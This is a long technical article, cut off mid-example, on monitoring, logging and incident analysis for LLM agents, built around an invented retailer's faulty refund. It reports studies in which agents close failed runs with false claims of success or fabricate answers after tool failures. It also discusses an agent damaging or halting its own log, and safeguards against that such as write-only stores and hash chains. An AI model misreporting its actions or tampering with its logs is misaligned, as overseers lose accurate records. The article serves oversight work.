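# Monitoring, logging and incident analysis for deployed LLM agent systems

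## How agent systems fail, and what software operations already offers

An LLM agent system connects a large language model (LLM) to code and tools that let it take actions such as issuing refunds, editing files and calling other agents. Operators use monitoring, logging and incident analysis to record what such a system does, notice when it fails, find out why, and prevent the same failure from recurring. Software engineers developed these practices for conventional programs, whose behaviour follows from their code. An agent's behaviour follows only partly from its code, so some of the practices apply unchanged and others need rebuilding.

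### One run, step by step

An agent is a language model that code runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. This code, called the harness, builds the prompt, runs the tools, handles errors and decides when to stop.

An invented retailer will serve as the example from here on, and its numbers are invented too. It has three agents, for refunds, invoices and payouts to sellers, which its developers copied from one template. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 48213, price €39, arrived cracked. The refund agent's run goes like this:

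1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments: look up order 48213.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation: one kettle, €39.00, delivered on Monday.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, which returns a second call, this time to the payment tool, with the amount in cents: 3900.
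5. The payment tool reports success. The harness calls the model once more, gets plain text telling the customer that the money is on its way, finds no further tool call in it and stops.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) treats this loop as the standard one and caps it at ten rounds. A run is everything from the request to the final result. Many runs are far longer than the one in the kettle example. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) say that runs that resolve software issues often take more than 40 steps.

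Occasionally, the refund agent passes the order number to the payment tool as the amount. The tool receives 48213, interprets it as €482.13 and pays, because it doesn't check the amount against the price of the kettle. The retailer has 20,000 refund runs a week and the fault occurs in 0.2% of them, or 40 a week. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for testing agents against recorded failures. Its six benchmark incidents include a refund sized to an order identifier, an invoice in the wrong currency and a payout to a substituted account. Chawla and Koul built the six cases themselves, so the inclusion of this fault makes it plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

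### The practices and their cycle

Operators of conventional services keep logs, metrics and traces. A log is a list of timestamped events. A metric is a number that they follow over time, such as refunds per hour or the share of calls that return an error. A trace is the ordered record of everything logged during one run, and it consists of spans: single timed operations, each with a link to the operation that started it. The kettle trace has three model calls and two tool calls, each a span. (Agent researchers often write "trajectory" for much the same record.)

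An alert is a rule that notifies a person when a metric crosses a limit. Practitioners writing on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) site in 2026 recommend alerting on metrics and debugging with traces, because traces hold too much detail for alerting and metrics hold too little for debugging.

After an incident, an event in which the system's use directly or indirectly caused harm, the team holds a review. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, says the review should be blameless, meaning that it should identify contributing causes without indicting any individual or team. Teams decide in advance which events require a review, such as data loss or a monitoring failure that left a person to find the problem by hand. O'Reilly's *Postmortem Culture*, the book edition of the same chapter, says that without some formal way of learning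 from incidents, they "may recur ad infinitum".

Engineers run regression tests after every change to check whether something that worked has stopped working. After fixing a bug, they add a permanent test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

These practices form a cycle. Operators record runs, notice a failure, find its cause, write the cause down and turn the failure into a test. They then apply the fix to every similar component (any part of the system they can change separately, such as an agent, a prompt or a tool wrapper) and watch for the same kind of bug to return. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier part of this cycle as four stages: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution.

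They also tried to measure what each stage adds. Their agent ran 32 small tasks, such as order processing, three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs, the researchers deliberately altered one decision, for example by making the agent pick the wrong order. A run passed only if the final state was correct and nothing unsafe had happened along the way. Without intervention, 25% of runs passed. Repairing runs after they ended corrected the final state in 99% of cases but raised the pass rate only to 50%, because a repair cannot undo an action that has already taken effect. Monitoring runs and interrupting them raised the pass rate to 85.4%. Identifying the faulty step saved two more runs, a difference well within chance. The monitor caught all 72 planted faults without a false alarm, but it should not be expected to do as well on natural faults, so the percentages are poor guides to live systems.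 The gap between a correct end state and a safe run probably does carry over to live systems, because even if the retailer recovers the €482.13 a week later, the money has still left its account.

The later part of the cycle matters because similar faults can occur elsewhere. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a single personal-assistant system in daily use for eight weeks. The system's developers repaired a missing import (the line that loads a library) in one place, and two days later an automated script introduced the same omission in eight others. The retailer's invoice and payout agents share a template, so they could also share a fault.

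### Why a failed run rarely happens twice

Debugging usually begins with making the failure happen again. With agents this is hard for several reasons, and the most familiar is sampling. For every possible next token (a word or part of one) the model computes a score yᵢ, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature, T, shifts probability toward the token with the highest score. At zero the software always takes that token, so identical requests should give identical text.

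Even at temperature zero, models often return different outputs for the same input. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, which Chawla and Koul cite, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same eight tasks ten times at temperature zero. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o did not return the same text all ten times for any of 100 college mathematics questions. A small Llama model on the researchers' own hardware, without the optimizations that speed up commercial serving, did repeat itself exactly, so they suspected that the variation came from how the commercial models were served.

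Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and its low-level routines add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes. Other customers' traffic therefore shifts the model's token scores very slightly, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied. The company sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York"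 and eight with "New York City". Routines that add in a fixed order made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model. A retailer that rents its model through a provider's interface cannot switch to these routines itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics processors also change the output.

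In an agent these small differences grow, because each model call takes the results of earlier calls as input. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 tasks. Repeated runs typically diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and went on to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in overall scores, and one model solved a third fewer tasks with it.

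An agent can get the same score on repeated runs while taking different actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports on clinical agents that placed medical orders from identical inputs. For one model with sampling on, the orders differed in substance in 28 of 43 groups of repeated runs, including three groups in which the dose differed. Across all settings, the orders differed but the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same in 38 groups, so a dashboard showing only verdicts would have missed the variation. In 36 of those 38 groups, every run failed.

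On a second run, the tools also read data that has changed since the first. Once the refund agent has paid out €482.13, the order record shows a refund, so the agent takes a different path when it runs the same request again.

If the fault were equally likely to affect every one of the retailer's requests, an engineer who re-ran a failed request 100 times would have an 18% chance of seeing it even once. After an attempted fix, five re-runs would have a 99% chance of all looking correct even if the fix hadn't worked. Some requests are presumably more prone to the fault than others, which would improve the odds of reproducing it, but nobody knows in advance by how much. Engineers usually get around this problem with replay, which serves the recorded model and tool results back to the harness.

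### Failures that return success

When a conventional program meets something it cannot handle, it often throws an exception, an error report that points to the place in the code. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can instead carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. A silent failure is a run that ends with a wrong result or action but no technical error. In the kettle refund, which was a silent failure, every call returned success, the run took the usual time and cost the usual amount, and the closing message was polite. Standard monitoring, which checks availability, response time and errors, would have found nothing, and neither would the cost alerts that the CNCF account recommends for catching agents stuck in loops.

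Wang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling agent told to keep a patient's appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the appointment first, then finds no free slot. Each tool call succeeds, and the only error is their order.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by models of late 2025, with simulated customers and a database that shows what happened. In 47% of the failed retail runs and 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent's last message reported an action that the records contradict. In retail, 895 of the 4,029 runs failed, so about one run in ten ended with a false assurance. The share among failed telecom runs was 3%, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently, but telecom was the only such setting in the study. The retailer's fault is harder to catch in one respect,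 because the database does contain a refund and only the amount is wrong.

Failures can also start in a tool. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) made tool calls fail on purpose and found that 6–26% of the affected runs ended in a confident, made-up answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) addresses faults in which the agent receives no error, because the tool's reply is well formed and carries a success code but contains the wrong number.

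Wu documents 22 silent incidents in the personal-assistant system, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one, the text of an error message got into the data for a nightly digest, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks, which all passed during most of the incidents. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. Wu studied one system and chose only silent incidents, so that share would be lower among failures in general. Still, Google lists discovery by hand as a trigger for a review, so most of these incidents would have qualified for one.

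### Instructions in prose, and someone else's model

Part of an agent's program is natural language, and no compiler checks it for ambiguity. If the retailer's template describes the payment field as "the order value", a model may occasionally fill in the order number, even though a person would understand the description. An instruction that looks harmless can also affect behavior far from its subject. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction that the company added to its coding agent's system prompt to curb long-winded answers. The instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm. After users complained, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time under a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop that they traced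 to the new instruction.

A provider usually owns the model and can change how it behaves, sometimes by accident, while the customer changes nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, in August and September 2025, the company sent some requests to the wrong servers and corrupted the output of others through a faulty configuration. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, according to InfoQ (2025). Routing was also "sticky", so a customer whose requests had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, and two companies with identical agents could have seen quite different results.

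Deliberate changes have the same effect. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent to make it faster, and reversed the decision a month later. That change and two others from the same spring, including the word limits, reached products such as the Claude Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents. Customers who called the model directly saw no difference. At first, even Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

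### The part that is still ordinary code

The tools, the permissions and the harness remain conventional software, with conventional bugs that can also be hard to find. The third of Anthropic's changes that spring was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A coding error cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it was doing things. The error got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find it. Once they had, they could correct a specific mistake in the code rather than try to change how a model behaves.

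Ordinary code can also limit the effects of a model's errors. In one of Wu's incidents, the agent saved notes under a filename that the surrounding software reserved for control messages, and users got no replies for 13 hours. The developers blocked the agent's tools from writing to that file instead of trying to teach the model about the filename.

All six remedies in Chawla and Koul's benchmark are guards of this sort, which are fixed checks in code that block an action before it takes effect. For the refund, they use a flat cap on the amount. The retailer would have to choose its own guard with some care, because a cap of €500 would let the kettle refund through, while a comparison with the price paid would stop it, whatever the model wrote.

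## Choosing what to log

Suppose an agent sometimes issues oversized refunds because it passes the order number as the amount. An engineer can write a guard against this only after learning the cause, which requires a log of a faulty run that includes the relevant details. Developers have to choose which details to log before the run happens, because re-running the request will rarely recover a field they left out.

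*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Most organize or analyze existing logs, while 16 are about producing them. The survey compares those 16 on ten criteria, which cover where a system records, what it records and how it captures the information.

### Where to record

A log can cover a whole run, a single call, or a message from one agent to another. Run-level records link the events in a run. In the kettle case, they show that an order look-up, a payment and a closing message all belonged to one customer's request. Call-level records list each model call and tool call separately, so an engineer can see which one went wrong.

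Logging runs and calls is enough for the refund agent while it works alone. But suppose the retailer adds a triage agent that reads complaints and passes those about damaged goods to the refund agent. If the triage agent mistakenly writes "refund 48213" in its handover, the refund agent's log shows only that it followed an instruction. To trace the error to the triage agent, the engineer needs the handover message and a link between the two runs.

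Wang, Sun and colleagues found that existing systems widely record model and tool calls but record the connections between agents less consistently. Besides both ends of an exchange, a log must identify the participants and how they are related. ReDel, a toolkit for agents that create other agents, does this by recording the messages between agents and the relationships among them as those relationships form.

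### What to record

Most logging systems keep inputs and results (prompts, responses, tool arguments, returned values), along with timing, token use and cost. They also usually keep some execution context, such as which agents took part and what state they were in. According to the survey, far fewer record permissions or the model's written reasoning. Logging code can read the common fields off the calls as they happen, but someone has to decide to expose permissions and reasoning and attach them to the right action.

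A permission record contains the authority under which a call ran: the credential, its scope and any limit on it. If the retailer thought the refund agent could pay out at most €100, the record would show whether that limit was in force. Authority is harder to trace when agents delegate to each other, because the refund agent may then act on rights it received from the triage agent. Mishra and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, route the agents' tool calls through a shared gateway, which links every action to the delegation behind it.

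None of the survey's ten criteria covers which versions of the prompt text, tool descriptions and harness were in use. This gap is surprising because prompts and models change often, and one of the first things an engineer will want to know about an incident is what had changed.

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and some providers return all of it or a summary. Written reasoning is useful because it can show a misreading that appears in no other field. However, it can leave out things that influenced the model's choice, or give a plausible account that doesn't match how the model reached it. If the refund agent had written "the order value is 48213", an engineer would look at the description of the payment field straight away, but the absence of such a line wouldn't rule out a misreading.

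Some tools reconstruct unrecorded reasoning. Watson, another system in the survey, produces candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. This reasoning is a guess made after the event. Wang, Sun and colleagues recommend that logs keep such inferred material distinct from what the system observed directly.

### How to capture it

Most systems in the survey capture information from inside the harness. For example, a developer might wrap the function that calls the payment tool so that its arguments and result are logged. The wrapper has access to the run's identifier, the agent's name and the prompt version. But it depends on the agent's framework and misses anything that happens outside the wrapped functions.

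The alternative is to intercept traffic at a boundary that the agent has to cross. AgentSight does this without any changes to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel when a chosen event occurs. Requests to a model provider are encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library, where the text is still readable. It also attaches probes to the kernel, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or use the network.

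This kind of interception is most useful when an agent can run arbitrary commands. A coding agent's harness might log only "run cleanup.sh", while the kernel probes record each of the 30 files the script deleted. But the probes can't record why the agent acted, which prompt version it was using or, without extra work, which run the action belonged to. Someone has to match the two kinds of record afterwards, and only a few of the surveyed systems combine them.

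A proxy is a simpler form of interception. The harness sends its model requests to an intermediate server, which keeps copies and passes the requests to the provider. The copies contain exactly what the model received, after the harness had trimmed or rearranged the conversation. A fault like Anthropic's spring 2026 bug, which kept deleting old reasoning from the conversation, would be visible in these copies but could be missing from a log of what the harness was supposed to send.

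Wrappers in the harness are probably enough for the retailer, with the payment provider's ledger as an independent check on the amounts. The survey also proposes logging in more detail once something looks suspicious. That would save storage but would not help with a silent failure such as the kettle refund.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A retailer that buys its monitoring software needs traces in a format the software can read. The usual choice is OpenTelemetry, an open-source CNCF project that provides libraries and shared formats for traces, metrics and logs. Its semantic conventions set standard names for spans and their attributes (named fields). The generative AI conventions add the prefix "gen_ai" to attributes specific to generative AI.

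Three kinds of span describe an agent's run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define `invoke_agent`, which covers one invocation of an agent from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the span for a model call, usually named `chat`, and `execute_tool` for a tool call. For the kettle refund they would contain the following:

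| Span | Part of the refund | Main attributes recorded by default, where available | Recorded only by opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The whole run | Agent name, ID and version; conversation ID; model | System instructions, tool definitions, messages |
| `chat` | Each of the three model calls | Model requested, model that answered, temperature, token counts, response ID, reason for stopping | System instructions, tool definitions, messages |
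| `execute_tool` | The order look-up and the payment | Tool name, description and call ID | Arguments, result |

OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate attributes for the requested model and the model that answered because the two names can differ. In its example, "gpt-4-0613" answers a request for "gpt-4". If a provider points the general name at a newer version, the second attribute shows the change. It would not have shown Anthropic's server faults of 2025, because the affected models' names stayed the same. The response ID is more useful in a case like that, since the customer can give it to the provider, which may be able to look up how it served the request.

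Tools are often the company's own code, so a ready-made library for tracing model calls may not cover them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand. A retailer that skipped this step would have three `chat` spans and no separate record of the payment.

#### From one agent to another

Every span carries the identifiers of its trace, itself and its parent, and monitoring software uses these to assemble the spans into a tree. Inside one process, the library passes the identifiers along automatically. When the triage agent calls a refund agent on another server, its library adds a `traceparent` header to the web request. The header holds the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier, a format version and a flag that indicates whether the caller is recording the trace. The refund agent's library reads the header and makes its `invoke_agent` span a child of the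 calling span. Business Tech Navigator illustrates the same mechanism with a router agent that calls a research agent.

If an intermediate service drops the header, the monitoring software displays two unrelated traces. The link can also break when agents communicate through a queue or a shared file, unless developers store the identifiers with the message. TrueFoundry notes that a separate set of conventions covers how this context is passed for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.

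#### Still in development

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* are widely used but unfinished. In spring 2026, they still had the status "Development", which means that names and structure can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists revisions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and release 1.41 split `invoke_agent` into one version for remote agents and another for agents in the same process.

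According to Datadog's *Open Source Hub*, the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, and the old address now holds only OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for AI systems, pointed out in August that the old definitions are deprecated only because they moved, and that the new repository is still labeled "Development".

These changes can break monitoring without causing an error. A dashboard that filters on `gen_ai.system` will show nothing for traces that use the new name. OpenTelemetry has told the makers of older tracing libraries to keep their existing output unless a user asks for the latest version, so two libraries in one system can use different names for the same thing. The retailer should record the version of the conventions with each trace.

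Providers have started to export OpenTelemetry traces directly. Anthropic added this to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Instrumenting agent frameworks takes more work, because engineers have to find where to add tracing in each framework's code, map its operations to OpenTelemetry's conventions and keep up with later changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of this work and engineers review the plan and the code.

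#### What the default leaves out

OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing libraries not record system instructions, messages to the model, its replies, or tool arguments and results unless the user opts in. This is a sound default because such content is bulky and often includes personal data, and a company may want fewer people to see it than to see response times.

Developers can keep the default and record no content. They can also put the content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing environments, or for live systems with manageable volumes and storage that meets privacy rules. The third option is to save the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with high volumes or sensitive data. As of spring 2026, its conventions did not include a common format for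 those references, so each company had to devise its own. Redaction and retention periods matter wherever the company stores the content.

A team that installs a tracing library and keeps its default settings therefore gets a trace of the kettle refund that omits the amount.

### What missing inputs cost: the TraceElephant experiment

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to diagnose a failure when parts of the record are missing. They ran three agent systems on public test tasks and collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed. The failures came from Captain-Agent (85), which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One (91), a fixed team under one coordinating agent; and SWE-Agent (44), a single agent that repairs software. They captured the runs with a proxy between each system and its model, and named the resulting collection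 TraceElephant.

Three people experienced in building such systems then labeled each failed run with the component responsible and the decisive step, meaning the step that made the failure unavoidable. The decisive step can come after the first mistake. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent accepts it, the decisive step is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then.

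The labeling was difficult even for experts. When they first labeled independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

The automated diagnoser was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could list the outputs of all steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. The researchers withheld the step inputs, the configuration, or both. The configuration included the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code.

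| Record given to the diagnoser | Component correct | Decisive step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs and configuration | 54% | 17% |

Withholding the inputs lowered accuracy on the decisive step by 11 percentage points, or about 24 of the 220 runs. Including the configuration raised accuracy by seven points when the diagnoser also had the inputs but by only two when it didn't, and a two-point difference could easily be chance. A simpler method, which pasted the whole trace into one prompt, showed nearly the same pattern. Its accuracy was 28% with everything, 18% without inputs, and 16% with neither inputs nor configuration.

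This is probably because outputs show the order in which agents acted but not the information each one had. An agent that received a wrong price and an agent that ignored a correct one can produce the same output. Chen and colleagues conclude that the important omission from output-only logs is this context, rather than written reasoning. They also re-examined Who&When, an older collection of 184 failed runs that contains only outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of those runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the log.

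A further condition let the diagnoser test its ideas by replay. It named up to three suspect steps and stated what each should have produced. The system then re-ran the task up to the suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the error, and checked whether the next three steps improved. It checked only three because random variation made longer comparisons unreliable. Accuracy on the decisive step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs, which is too few to establish that replay helped. Improvement over three steps also doesn't show that the whole task would have succeeded.

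These percentages are of limited use to an operator for several reasons. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would very probably find more of the faults. They might also be better at filling in missing context, so the gap between full and partial traces could be smaller today. In the main experiments, the diagnoser had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Without these, its accuracy on full traces fell to 26%, and an operator investigating a live failure often doesn't have the correct answer. The runs came from three systems working on public test tasks, with no real customers or payments. Many were also much longer than a refund run, with Captain-Agent averaging 20 model calls and Magentic-One 29.

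Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The diagnoser identified 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A retailer that kept only the last few steps before a complaint would lose the early steps, which it needed most.

The experiment probably understates how much OpenTelemetry's default settings hinder diagnosis. Even in the condition with the least information, the diagnoser had the output of every step, including any tool arguments and results the proxy had captured, all of which a default trace omits.

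### One faulty refund, field by field

The tree below shows the spans of the faulty kettle refund. An asterisk marks each field an engineer needs to fully explain the fault.

```
invoke_agent refund-agent
│     agent version*
│     system instructions*, tool definitions*
│
├── chat
│     output: call look_up_order, order 48213
│
├── execute_tool look_up_order
│     result: kettle, price €39.00*
│
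├── chat
│     input exactly as sent*
│     output: call pay_refund, amount 48213*
│
├── execute_tool pay_refund
│     arguments received: amount 48213*
│     result: success
│
└── chat
      output: the refund is on its way
```

Every marked field except the agent version is opt-in. With the default settings, the engineer gets the same tree with names, times and token counts, which looks like the tree of any of the 19,960 correct refunds that week. The payment provider's ledger records the €482.13 payment but not the reason for it.

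Adding the arguments of the payment call reveals that the amount matches the order number. That narrows the search without ending it, because at least four different faults would produce this match:

- The look-up tool returned the order number in the price field. The recorded result, €39.00, rules this out.
- The harness cut the look-up result from the conversation before the second model call, so the model never received the price. Only the input exactly as sent can settle this.
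- The model wrote 3900, and a bug in the tool wrapper swapped two fields on the way to the payment service. The engineer can check by comparing the model's output with the arguments that the tool received.
- The model had the right price and wrote the order number anyway. In that case the tool definition becomes the main suspect, and there the engineer finds the amount described as "the order value".

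Each fault needs a different repair, to the look-up tool, the harness, the wrapper or the description. An engineer who had only the payment arguments would have to guess which one to fix, and might rewrite the description while a bug in the wrapper kept causing overpayments to customers.

Even the full trace of one run doesn't prove that the wording caused the error, since the same wording led to a correct refund in 99.8% of cases. But if the logged versions show that all 40 faulty runs used the latest template and none of the thousands of runs on the previous one failed, the engineer has good reason to compare the two texts.

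#### Recording only a sample

Companies often save money by keeping only some of their traces. If the retailer kept the content of a random 1% of its runs, it would capture an average of 0.4 of its 40 faulty refunds a week, and the chance of capturing none in a given week would be 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. It couldn't select the faulty runs for storage, because they look like the others at the time. It would do better to keep the content of every run that moves money and sample the harmless ones, such as questions about opening hours.

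Long runs take up more space than one might expect, because the harness sends the whole conversation again with every model call. If each of n calls adds m tokens, a log that stores every input in full holds

m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. For 40 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, the total is 820,000 tokens, although the conversation has only 40,000. The log can avoid the repetition by storing each message once and keeping, for every call, an ordered list of references to the messages that the harness sent. The list matters, because a harness may drop or shorten earlier messages, and an engineer who simply joined all the stored messages together would get an input that the model never received.

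### A minimum list of fields

Researchers do not yet know how little a log can contain and still be enough to diagnose a failure. Wang, Sun and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest removing one type of record at a time to see which analyses fail, as Chen and colleagues did with inputs and configuration. They also expect the answer to depend on the log's purpose, since a log that is enough to detect a failure may not be enough to explain it. The list below is for explaining failures and is based on the TraceElephant results and the refund example, not on a test of each field.

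- **Identity and links:** the trace identifier, each span's identifier and its parent's, the agent's name, and the sender and recipient of any message between agents.
- **Timing and status:** the start, end, status and token counts of each call.
- **Model version:** the name requested, the name returned, the provider's response ID, and settings such as temperature.
- **Prompt version:** a fingerprint computed from the exact system instructions, with the text itself stored once per version.
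- **Tool versions:** the release of each tool's code, and the description of the tool that the model received.
- **Harness version:** the release of the code and its settings, such as the maximum number of rounds.
- **Model inputs:** everything that the harness sent, in the order in which it sent it.
- **Model outputs:** everything that came back, including tool calls in their original form and any reasoning that the provider returned.
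- **Tool calls:** the arguments that the tool received and the result that it returned.
- **Permissions:** the credential for each tool call, its limits, and any approval by a person.
- **Outcome:** what changed in the outside system, such as the amount in the payment ledger.

A fingerprint is safer than a manually updated version number because it changes whenever the text does, while a developer can edit the text and forget to update the number. Storing prompts and tool descriptions once per version also removes much of the reason for leaving them out of the logs. One copy covers thousands of runs, so they take up little space, and in a system like the retailer's they contain no customer data.

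The retailer would have to add some of these fields itself. As of spring 2026, the OpenTelemetry conventions had an attribute for the agent's version but none specifically for the versions of its prompt and tools, and the `execute_tool` span had none for permissions. OpenTelemetry accepts additional attributes, so adding these takes a few lines of code in the harness.

Developers can check a log before they need it by picking a finished run at random and trying to rebuild, from the log alone, the exact request the harness sent in the second model call. They compare their version with a copy that a proxy captured. Any difference points to something the log is missing or something the harness changed after logging it.

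## Storing logs: privacy, tampering, retention and legal duties

A full trace of the kettle refund includes the customer's own words, so the log can contain personal details the retailer never asked for. A complaint might include a phone number, a neighbour's address for the courier, or a mention that the cracked kettle scalded someone who takes blood thinners.

Wang, Sun and colleagues separate a trace's structure (such as span types, model identifiers and the links between spans) from its content, which is mostly free text. The content holds most of the private information and most of what an engineer needs to explain a failure like the kettle refund.

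*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends keeping logs complete enough to trace the events behind an incident while collecting only strictly necessary data, and acknowledges that these two aims conflict. "Strictly necessary" is hard to apply to logs because nobody knows before a failure which fields will explain it.

### Ways to protect private content

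The retailer could redact its traces, which means removing names, addresses and card numbers before storage. This keeps the removed data from leaking but also makes it unrecoverable. Redaction software often looks for patterns, which can match the wrong text. German postcodes have five digits, so a rule that deletes them would also delete the order number 48213 and the identical amount in the payment call. The engineer would then lose the match that revealed the fault. The software would probably also miss "the lady above the bakery", which could identify someone.

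Consistent tokens preserve more information. The software replaces each sensitive value with a made-up label, always using the same label for the same value. If 48213 becomes V7Q2 everywhere, the engineer can still see that the refund amount matches the order number. The software must replace the value wherever it occurs, because if it changes only the order-number field, the amount remains 48213 and the two no longer match. Tokens also hide a value's size and format, so the engineer couldn't tell that the refund was more than 12 times the price.

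The labels should be computed with a secret key. Otherwise, anyone who knew the method could run every five-digit number through it and see which one gives V7Q2. Even with a key, the labels link all of a customer's runs, and a pattern of purchases may be enough to identify the person. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information despite such measures.

Encryption keeps all of the content. The retailer would encrypt everything it stores, give a few investigators access, and log who opened which trace and why. Encryption makes investigations slower and more intrusive. To find the other 39 faulty refunds of the week, an engineer might have to decrypt all 20,000 runs, nearly all of them from customers whose refunds were correct. The private data also still exists, so a stolen key would expose it. Using a different key for each week's traces limits the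 damage, and destroying a week's key makes every copy of that week's content unreadable, including the backups.

The retailer could also delete content after, say, 30 days and keep the structure for a year. Faults discovered late would then be harder to investigate. The longest silent incident in the personal-assistant system that Wu followed lasted 60 days, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the content from the first month before anyone noticed the fault. Before deletion, a script can calculate a few facts to keep with the structure, such as whether a refund exceeded the price, but this helps only with faults that someone has anticipated. Once an investigation starts, the team should copy the relevant traces to a case file that is exempt from the deletion schedule.

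For the refund agent, encryption with a fixed deletion date is probably the best choice, because an engineer needs the exact amounts and messages to find the cause. Redaction is better for values that no investigation should need, such as card numbers, passwords and the credentials used for tool calls. For those credentials, the log needs to include only the name and limits.

### When the agent can change its own log

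An agent that can write files can also damage its log. A coding agent asked to free up disk space might delete a folder of old traces by mistake, and an attacker who has gained control of an agent might damage the log on purpose. Sidhu and colleagues recommend making logs tamper-evident, so that people can detect unauthorized changes, and recording every access to them.

The best protection is to keep the log out of the agent's reach. The harness sends each entry, as soon as it occurs, to a store under a separate account. The harness's credential can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. If the agent can run commands on the same machine as the harness, it might find this credential and add false entries, but it couldn't remove the true ones. It could also stop the logging process. Consecutive entry numbers and a regular "still running" signal would reveal a gap in the log, though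 not what happened during it.

A write-only credential doesn't restrain the people who run the store, or anyone who breaks into it. A hash chain makes their changes visible. A hash function computes a text's fingerprint, which changes completely if a single character does. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

Here are three entries from the kettle refund. The fingerprints are invented and shortened, since real ones often have 64 characters.

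```
1  look_up_order returned: kettle, €39.00    H(entry 1)        = a41f
2  pay_refund received: amount 48213         H(a41f + entry 2) = 7c09
3  pay_refund returned: success              H(7c09 + entry 3) = e2d5
```

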